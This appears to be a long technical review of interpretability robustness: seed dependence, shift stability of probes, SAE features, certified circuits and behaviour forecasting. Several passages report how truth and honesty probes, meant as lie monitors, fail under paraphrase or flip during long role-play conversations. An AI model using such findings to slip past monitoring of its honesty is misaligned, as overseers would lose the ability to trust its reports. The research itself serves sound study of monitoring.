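Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, compared training runs without the usual randomness. They made two copies of an image classifier, changed one very slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then blended the two sets of trained weights in different proportions and measured how far the blend's loss rose above the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions. The largest rise is the loss barrier. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and an equal blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4. A barrier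 near zero suggests that the two runs found essentially the same solution.

Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect when the researchers made them just 0.5% of the way through training. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other didn't lower the barrier, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their neurons. However, a better matching method might have found a closer fit. A wider, shallower network and a slower start to training made the runs more stable but didn't remove the effect.

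Language models trained from different random seeds can get better at prediction while becoming less like one another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes. Between training steps 16 and 256, the runs became more alike because they were all learning how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Prediction error fell throughout.

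The runs agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began, and averaging over all words hides this increase. Sparse autoencoders likewise agreed least on rare features, which, like rare words, have few examples in the training data.

Path dependence also differs from one property to another. For example, the seed hardly affects when those heads form, but it does affect which layer they form in. So it is wrong to call a whole network path-dependent just because its weights are, or to assume that every property recurs because one does.

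A property can also recur because all runs pass through the same early stage, even if the finished networks don't need the property. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) discusses neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class. Later work found that these neurons, which once looked like good units for interpretation, harm performance and are left over from early training. Comparing finished networks from many seeds would not reveal this, but following one run from the start might.

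### Does an auditor of one model need other seeds?

An auditor might object that only one network is in use. If ablation shows that an attention head in this network copies names, that finding holds even if training with other seeds produces no such head. Retraining would then take a lot of compute to study networks that nobody uses.

The objection is correct for claims about one network. Sellam and colleagues distinguish between a model "artifact" and the procedure that produced it, and only claims about the procedure need several runs. Trott makes the same distinction using two terms from psychology, "idiographic" for research that describes an individual case and "nomothetic" for research that looks for general rules. Biderman and colleagues see comparing seeds as a decision to treat the details of each run as noise. That decision is wrong if the auditor wants to know those details.

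Biderman and colleagues note that researchers often confuse two questions when they study which training examples caused a behaviour. The first is what would happen, on average, if we reshuffled the data and retrained without a certain example. The second is how that example affected one particular trained network. The answers can differ because examples that come late in training have more influence.

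Trott answers one objection by noting that most interpretability research does aim at general claims. If circuits recur, researchers can build up a catalogue of them, but if they don't, every important model needs a fresh study. A second objection is that automated tools may soon make fresh studies easy. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike and how, both to describe what the tools find and to show that the field is making progress. A third objection is that most developers don't release extra seeds, to which Trott responds that a question can be important even if it is hard to study.

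These are good reasons for scientists to care about seeds, but an auditor could accept them all and still study only one network. Auditors have a more practical reason to care, because they rarely rely on evidence from one network alone. They may use a monitoring method validated on smaller models, or assume that a head works as similar heads do elsewhere. Both rely on findings that hold across a kind of network. Auditors also can't apply their findings to a retrained replacement unless they know that the property returns when the model is retrained.

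Claims about the outside world need still more support. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a circuit found in a model trained on disease data. Researchers shouldn't treat the circuit as an account of the disease unless it appears consistently across runs with different starting weights. Even then, the circuit could reflect a flaw in the data that every run learned.

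### Substitutes for retraining a large model

Sellam and colleagues used about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips for each BERT training run, so 59 runs would take about 100,000 hours. Current models are far larger, and developers usually train them once, so researchers have to use indirect evidence to judge whether a property would appear again if a model were retrained.

The best substitute is a public set of models trained with several seeds. Examples are the MultiBERTs, the PolyPythias, GPT-2 models from the Mistral project, and 20 models that Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained to study the reliability of benchmarks (*Signal and Noise*, 2025).

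| Set of models | Parameters | Runs per size | Lower bound if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | about 110 million | 25 | 0.89 |
| Mistral GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 5 | 0.55 |
| PolyPythias, with the original runs | 14 to 410 million | 10 | 0.74 |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1 billion | 10 sets of starting weights; 10 data orders | 0.74 for each group |

According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but didn't release them. None of the public sets can establish that a property appears in 95% of runs, even if every run in the set has it.

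Researchers can also train smaller replicas of the model they care about. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning training data, measured variation between seeds only in its smallest models, with 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. But variation changes with size. The larger Pythia models became more similar late in training and the smallest didn't, so small replicas can exaggerate disagreement. They can also hide it, as in the question task, where models with three layers formed one group but models with six layers split into two.

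A few seeds at a larger size can at least show that a result varies with the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training on artificial data before ordinary text. Most of its experiments used a single run because of the cost, but its main 3-billion-parameter configuration had three seeds. On most tasks the effect had the same sign in all three runs, but on a grammar test it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. If the researchers had run only one of these seeds, they might have reported either a benefit or a harm.

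Repeating fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating pre-training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran the same fine-tuning with different seeds to find out how much results vary when nothing else changes. The variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from testing on a limited number of questions. Such reruns help in judging a fine-tuning method, but they all start from the same pretrained network. If a head existed before fine-tuning, finding it in every copy doesn't show that another pre-training run would produce it. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers, which varies more of the network, but the earlier layers still start from the same weights in every run.

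How much fine-tuning runs vary can depend on how long the model was pre-trained. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning is generally more stable than training from scratch, but that longer pre-training sometimes made it less stable. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training gave the largest barriers.

Checkpoints from the end of a single run require no extra training if the developer has saved them. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs. Differences in this fluctuation accounted for 82% of the variation across benchmarks in noise from starting weights, and 86% in noise from data order. Checkpoints can therefore indicate which scores are noisy. They are a poor guide to whether a property would appear again in a new run, because they all come from the same run. If a run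 has ended up in one of two clusters, its last 30 checkpoints will probably all be in that cluster, so they count as one trial.

Comparing different model families avoids the shared history and also varies the architecture and training method. If a property appears in all of them, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training setup, though it may still come from internet text they were all trained on. If it is missing from one family, the cause could be the seed, the data, the architecture or the training method, and the comparison can't show which.

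## Does the property hold on inputs unlike those on which it was found?

Changing the inputs can reveal a shortcut that training with more seeds can't, because every run shares it, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. To test shift stability, researchers change the inputs, for example by using new wording or a different task, and measure the property again. The score usually falls, but only some causes of a fall count against the property.

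### Why a score can fall

Suppose a probe reads from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, and it does badly on a new set of statements. There are three possible explanations:

- The network represents truth differently for the new statements.
- The network represents truth as before, but the probe had learned to read something else that went along with truth in its training data.
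- The new statements carry less information. Nobody can judge "She was born in 1912" without knowing who she is.

A useful first check is to train a fresh probe on some of the new statements and test it on the rest. If it does well, the activations still contain the information, so the new statements don't explain the old probe's failure. The cause could still be either the network or the old probe itself.

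For example, suppose one unit of the model is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is 2 for formal text and −2 for slang. If every true statement in the training data is formal and every false one is slang, a probe that adds the two units works perfectly. If the new statements reverse this pattern, the sum is −1 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so the probe gets all of them wrong. A probe that read only the first unit would fail in the same way if that unit's sign flipped on the new statements. In both cases, a new probe trained on the new statements would work.

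Training a probe on the old and new statements together can distinguish these cases. If only the style changed, the probe can learn to use the first unit and ignore the second. If the first unit changed sign, no fixed weight on that unit works for both sets.

| Result on the new inputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The old probe fails, but a probe trained on both sets works on both | The old probe read the wrong thing |
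| A fresh probe works, but no single probe works on both sets | The network represents the concept differently |
| A fresh probe fails, although the inputs contain the information | The network has lost the information, or holds it where the probe doesn't look |
| A fresh probe fails, and the inputs contain less information | The inputs |

### Probes that predict wrong answers

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their test suite, ProbeDrift, uses a score called the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The researcher discards answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates as least reliable, and plots the average correctness of the rest. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for a random order and for an oracle that always discards the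 worst remaining answer:

PRR = (probe's area − random area) / (oracle's area − random area).

A perfect probe has a PRR of 1, and a probe at chance has a PRR of 0. Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. The oracle discards both wrong answers first, so the average correctness of the remaining answers starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.667, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.792. The mean for a random order is 0.5. A probe that discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gets 0.5, 0.667, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.667. If we use the means as areas, its PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57.

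The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three question-answering datasets. Only the probe's training data changes from column to column.

| Activations the probe reads | Trained on the tested dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained only on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

The two layers differ much more in the last column than their scores in the first column suggest. The same is true of other design choices. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and one that read only the last token scored 0.57. When the training data came from a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09.

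Stacey and colleagues also compared the probes with the probability the model assigned to its own answer. This measure needs no training, so there is no training data for new inputs to differ from. It scored 0.57 on short answers from Llama. When the other methods were tested on inputs unlike their training data, only one, a hybrid that also uses the answer's probability, scored higher. On long answers, the measure was no better than chance.

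New probes trained on each dataset still worked, which rules out the inputs as the main cause of the old probes' failure. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. The new probes' success alone can't establish this, because the old probes may have missed a relationship that holds across all the datasets.

The size of the drop also depends on how the answers are graded. For Llama's short answers, middle-layer probes trained on a different task kept 56% of their original score when the answers were graded with an automatic measure of factual consistency, and 71% when they were graded with another language model.

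### When the inputs carry less information

To judge whether the inputs are to blame, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from a few simple inputs that the researcher specifies in advance. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers a share of it:

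share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers on a task for which both reference points can be calculated exactly. Each example contains several studies of the same effect, each with a result and a known sampling variance, σ². The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the model isn't given. To combine the results well, the model has to estimate τ² from their spread and give each study a weight of 1/(σ² + τ²). The probe's target is the logarithm of the total weight, and the floor is how well the sampling variances alone can predict it.

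In the shifted data, sampling variance made up a median of 71% of the variance in a study's result, up from 31%. The scores are R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction accounts for.

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the probe recovered about the same share of the available information about τ². When sampling error dominates, the scatter of the results contains little of that information, so no method could have done much better.

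The model still became worse at its task. On familiar data, its error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows τ², but on shifted data it was 2.1 to 2.6 times as large. A representation can therefore remain as informative as the inputs allow while the model's output gets worse.

For language models, nobody can calculate the ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1 and estimates the floor from the text alone. Comparing a published result with this floor can change how we interpret it. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations were 94 to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only short sequences of words or letters from the conversation reached 92 to 98%.

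### Directions for truth

Garg also re-examined the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark, who proposed in 2023 that language models represent the truth of a statement along one direction. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier given only the wording was 97 to 99% accurate, so a good probe score there is little evidence about the network. Transfer to another subject was much better evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier trained the same way was 49% accurate, about chance. Changing the inputs can strengthen the case for a property by ruling out a simpler explanation.

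Other studies found that truth probes transfer to some new inputs but not to others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements worked on pairs of statements joined by "and", but less well on pairs joined by "or". In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes transferred to short conversations that ended with a lie but did very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

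A direction can stop separating examples when the inputs are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" in five model architectures using AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing a few words lowered it about as much as translating the question into another language and back, which suggests that the direction depended on exact wording. These models were fine-tuned on incorrect answers, so their honesty direction may differ from the truth direction of an ordinary model.

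All these results come from applying old probes to new inputs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) adds a joint probe, trained on several kinds of truth and lying together. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the others, but a probe trained on one kind of lying, called "expectation inverted" in the study, had an AUC of about 0.28 on them. A score that far below 0.5 means the information is present but the probe's answers are reversed, since flipping every answer would give 0.72. The joint probe did well on every kind, so the network had a direction that worked for all of them, which the narrower probes had missed.

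In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order, or translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered set, using ten models. On one set of simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUCs of at least 0.96, and the scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. They measured how unlike ordinary writing the text was by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text a low probability.

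This is evidence that the representation itself gets worse, though heavy typos can also destroy information that a person would need. Changes in word order and translation are better tests because they leave the facts intact. The probes read only the last token of each statement, so they could miss information that had moved elsewhere. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true avoids that problem, and those answers also got worse.

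The result was different for negation. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes failed on negated statements, but Haller and colleagues found that a newly trained nonlinear probe did as well on them as on the originals, so the earlier failures were due to the probes.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it processed true and false answers to yes/no questions. Their measure is

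margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q and the sum runs over all questions. If the probe gives a correct answer 2 and the wrong one −1, that question contributes 3. If the two scores swap, it contributes −3.

In the first experiment, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything with the opposite of the truth. After a few exchanges, the margin became negative. The probe might have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both with and without this instruction.

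The new probe passed the opposite-day test but failed elsewhere. During a long conversation about the model's consciousness, and another in which it came to describe itself as a god, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras, the subject of the second conversation, also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

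Replaying a script from another model had much the same effect, so the model didn't need to have written the conversation itself. When two chatbots in the script argued about whether they were conscious, the margin went back and forth with each side's turn. It changed much less after a story that was clearly fiction. Lampinen and colleagues think the representation may follow the role the model is playing.

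If so, the diagnosis depends on how the direction is labeled. Someone who calls it "factual" would say that the network now represents facts differently, while someone who calls it "what the current role would assert" could say that the network has been consistent and that "factual" was the wrong label. Either way, a monitor meant to detect falsehoods fails.

Steering was also unreliable, because the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. These experiments covered few conversations and don't show that the directions the probe found cause the model's answers.

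Larger models may be less stable. The conversations had a weaker effect on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and little effect on the 4-billion-parameter one. In Haller and colleagues' tests, the nonlinear probe's scores fell fastest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. But the models' own judgements of truth became slightly more robust with size.

### Features of sparse autoencoders

An input can be new to an SAE but familiar to the network it describes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, using only text. A feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it. Claude 3 Sonnet could already process images, so it had probably learned to represent the bridge similarly in both. This is good evidence that some features carry over from text to images. But Templeton and colleagues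 chose examples like this one for their clear interpretations, and a few such features don't show that the SAE's features as a whole describe images well.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a test of whether a dictionary suits new data. In an SAE that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, no feature should fire only when another one does. Suppose an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature are perpendicular, and "dog" fires only with "animal". Representing a dog then takes an activity of 1 from each, or 2 in total. A single feature pointing midway between them could represent the dog with an activity of √2, about 1.41, which gives a smaller penalty. Real SAEs met conditions of this kind on their training data and increasingly violated them on datasets less like it. The test needs no labels, but a violation shows only that training on the new data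 would have produced a different dictionary, so the old features may still be meaningful.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain the failure geometrically in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. Activations vary mostly within a limited set of directions, and a shift in the inputs rotates that set away from the one the SAE learned. They call the distance between the two sets the faithfulness gap and prove that it controls how much of the new activations the SAE's old dictionary misses. If all the new activations lie on a line at 30 degrees to the only line the dictionary covers, the dictionary misses sin²(30°), or 25%, of their squared length.

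To fix this, they estimate the new directions from unlabelled examples, rotate the dictionary to match and then adjust it slightly. The network and the SAE's encoder stay the same, so each input activates the same features as before. In tests of whether the features affected the model's output as the explanation implied, the adjusted dictionary did at least as well as one retrained on the new data, so much of the failure came from the old dictionary. However, a feature whose direction has moved may have changed meaning, even if it fires on the same inputs.

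A researcher can also pick the wrong feature from a good dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that show whether the model can answer a question from the information it has. The best features were about 80% accurate on the dataset used to find them, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. The accuracy of both varied widely on other datasets. In one layer, good features existed for three of the other datasets, but the search on the original dataset had picked different ones. Combining several of the chosen features improved accuracy on familiar data but not on the new datasets.

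Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can transfer better than the activations they come from. For most of the vision models in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers built on SAE features did better than classifiers built on the original activations when tested on images unlike their training images. The exception was ResNet, which had been trained only on ImageNet photos. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the sparsity penalty, so it probably came from sparsity.

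SAEs can also miss information that the activations contain. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier trained on the original activations scored 0.998 out of 1 on a set of pictures, while the best combinations of features from two types of SAE scored 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had more help from labels, so the comparison somewhat favors it. According to the same study, a feature that doesn't activate on unfamiliar inputs may still be a poor detector, because it also misses many examples of its own concept.

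### Circuits with a guarantee

Circuit-finding methods start from a set of examples, and a different set can give a different circuit, as happened when researchers paraphrased prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) limit this dependence in *Certified Circuits*. They take examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, delete each with probability p and run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest. They do this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it almost certainly appears in more than a share τ of such runs. If neither inclusion nor exclusion reaches that share, their method abstains and leaves the component out.

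The guarantee comes from the deletions. If someone replaces one photograph, a share p of the runs would have deleted it anyway, so their results stay the same. One replacement can therefore change a component's vote by at most 1 − p, and r replacements can change it by at most 1 − pʳ. A component with a vote above τ keeps its majority if pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, which allows for

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

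changes, rounded down. Anani and colleagues mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 for images. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced photograph. Deleting 90% of the examples in each run would raise this to five and deleting 99% to 59, but the method would need a large set of examples to have enough left.

The paper describes the circuit as unchanged within this limit, but the argument shows only that a majority vote remains a majority. After one replacement, a vote just above 95% could fall to just above 55%, and the method would then abstain on that component. The guarantee also applies only to the examples used to find the circuit. It doesn't cover retrained networks or new kinds of input, for which the evidence is experimental.

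Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in the image classifier ResNet-101, then searched again using four shifted sets of images. Certified circuits typically overlapped more with their rediscovered versions than ordinary circuits did, with an improvement of 100% on OOD-CV and 85% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, which contains semantic anomalies, the overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds of circuit. The comparison used the circuit size at which certified circuits had their largest lead in accuracy, which may make them look better than they would at other sizes.

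The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, certified circuits classified 94% of images correctly, ordinary circuits 60%, and the full network only 7%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would have scored 100%. Because the full network misclassifies 93% of these images, a circuit that gets most of them right is a poor account of what the network does with them, though it may still explain how the network recognises the class when it succeeds.

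### The same outputs from a different computation

Some tools replace part of a network with something easier to understand. One is the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input using sparse features. It can match the layer's outputs on familiar data and still compute them differently.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, studies a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this computation. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, much more common than the rest. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this input and produces the whole output at once. This shortcut lowers the sparsity penalty because it uses one active feature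 instead of three.

A simplified version with three nonnegative inputs shows how the shortcut can fail. Suppose the replacement has one feature that adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to all three outputs. It also has one feature for each input, which fires only if that input is larger than the other two combined. The feature for x₁ adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) to the first output, and the other two work the same way.

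| Input | Original layer | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The replacement looks nearly perfect if almost all the training data are like the first two inputs. It fails on the third because it never computed each output from its own input. The original layer works the same way on all three, so it would be wrong to conclude from the third result that the network had changed its mechanism.

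Researchers can sometimes see the difference even on familiar data by comparing slopes as well as outputs. A small change in the first input affects only the first output in the original layer, but at (1, 1, 1) it affects all three outputs in the replacement. When Olah added a penalty for such differences to the transcoder's training, the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He calls the work very preliminary and says a transcoder might learn to match the slopes without matching the mechanism. He also doesn't think a perfect match would be desirable in real networks, where neurons that serve several features blur the slopes.

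### How to state a claim of shift stability

The claim "this direction is robust" is too vague to check unless it specifies the shift, including what the inputs are new to. For example, pictures were new to Templeton and colleagues' SAEs but not to Claude. The claim should also cover only shifts that were tested, since the probe that still worked on opposite day failed in other conversations.

A claim that a property holds on shifted inputs should include the size of the shift, but no single measure is adequate. In Haller and colleagues' tests, perplexity predicted the damage from typos and changed word order fairly well, but translation did more damage while barely changing perplexity. The faithfulness gap measures how far the activations have moved, and they can move far without affecting the concept of interest. It is safer to report such a number with a plain description of the change,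 and to test several degrees of that change. Stacey and colleagues found that 54% of the papers they surveyed tested only one type of shift, and that no two used the same combination of datasets.

The choice of measure matters because a feature can keep firing on the right inputs after its effect on the output has changed, and a circuit can stay accurate while its components change. Researchers should also report the score on familiar inputs, a baseline score from simple inputs, and the result of a newly trained probe or a new search.

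A claim about the middle-layer probes could read: "In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on a different task had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.25 on three question-answering datasets, compared with 0.58 for probes trained on those datasets." Including the 0.58, a measure of how much information a new probe can still extract, lets readers see that most of the loss comes from using the old probe.

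## Can internals seen on familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

We can test a property by examining a network only on familiar inputs, then using the property to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar ones. This is a stricter test than measuring the property again on new inputs, because a property can hold on every input tested without helping to predict the network's behaviour.

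### One hundred copies of BERT

Ordinary test scores are a poor basis for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On new examples from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

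McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

| Test | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of example | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
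| Of these, pairs that swap subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, pairs with a passive first sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so most copies relied heavily on the shortcut, but to very different degrees. All of them failed on the passive sentences. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training has many solutions that work equally well on familiar data, and that small random choices determine which one a run reaches.

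They also expected more variation if pre-training used a new seed too, and Sellam and colleagues confirmed this with the MultiBERTs. On the HANS pairs where shortcuts fail, two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network agreed 88% of the time, while copies of different pretrained networks agreed 82% of the time. The training software also matters. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that BERT-base averaged 54% on all of HANS with one training program and 69% with another, although it scored about 84% on familiar examples with both.

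*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same pattern in other applications of machine learning. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on ordinary tests but differ on harder ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found that the seed still caused significant variance in larger language models' scores and individual answers, even on standard benchmarks.

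### Telling the copies apart without the harder test

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that familiar data can reveal differences between networks that are not visible in their test scores. They blended the weights of each pair of McCoy's 100 models and measured a version of the loss barrier, the resulting rise in loss, on familiar examples.

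The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and high ones between them. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one took some account of syntax. Cluster membership predicted HANS scores much better than sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises around a single model. Cluster membership also predicted how models that detect duplicate questions handled changes in word order. Models near the centre of a cluster stayed in it as training continued, so researchers might be able to predict a model's behaviour before training ends.

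This forecast has two weaknesses. The clusters also differed in their scores on familiar examples, so ordinary tests could detect some of the difference. And a barrier shows that two models differ but not how, so someone still had to run HANS to find out which cluster ignored syntax.

### Bracket strings with two possible rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for an internal sign whose meaning would suggest the forecast. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), they trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

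- **Counting:** a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nesting:** a string is valid if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The unfamiliar strings satisfied only the counting rule, as in this example:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
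| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts the string because the total ends at 0, but the nesting rule rejects it because the total falls below 0 at positions 3 and 5. A network's nesting score is the share of 1,000 such strings that it rejects.

The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations, using five seeds for the starting weights and three for the data order. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 of the 270 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, but only three rejected every string. Another 18 judged strings by their first bracket, perhaps because of a mechanism left over from early training. In some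 cases, changing only one of the two seeds moved the nesting score by more than 90 percentage points.

### What the attention heads predict

A network gives its verdict at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined where each head attends from that marker. They looked for heads whose attention separates the positions where the total is below 0 from all the others. In the example, a head might give an attention of 0.3 to each of positions 3 and 5, and at most 0.1 to any other position. A head that gives positions 3 and 5 less attention than all the others also counts. A head qualified as hierarchical if it separated the positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

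Among familiar strings, only invalid ones can fall below 0, and a network could reject those just by counting. A network that tracks where strings fall below 0 is therefore computing something that the counting rule doesn't need, which is a reason to suspect that it follows the nesting rule.

The forecast was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head had a nesting score above 50%. But 32% of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head, perhaps because a transformer can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule or had a hierarchical head.

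Li and colleagues also compared the heads with two other predictors of whether a network follows the nesting rule: five general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight, and the training settings alone. The table gives AUCs for networks not used to fit the predictor.

| Basis of the forecast | Other networks with the same settings available | No networks with the same depth and weight decay available |
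|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already tested similar networks can thus forecast better from the settings than from the heads. The internals are useful when the settings are new, because forecasting from the settings alone is then close to guessing. However, forecasts from the internals are also less accurate for new settings.

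### Removing a head that predicts nesting

Most hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where the total is below 0. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string also ends below 0, and otherwise attend more to positions where the total is 0 or above. All the unfamiliar strings end at 0, so sign-matching heads should attend more to those positions.

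To test whether the heads cause nesting behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head in a network attend equally to all earlier tokens. The nesting score fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply the rule, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Both types of head were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads reduced nesting behaviour. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

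However, Li and colleagues had sorted these heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the forecast requires, ablation tended to lower the nesting score for both types. The two groupings differ partly because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to the positions below 0 on unfamiliar ones. There is therefore good evidence that a predictive head can suppress the behaviour it predicts, but not that the heads used for the forecast usually do so.

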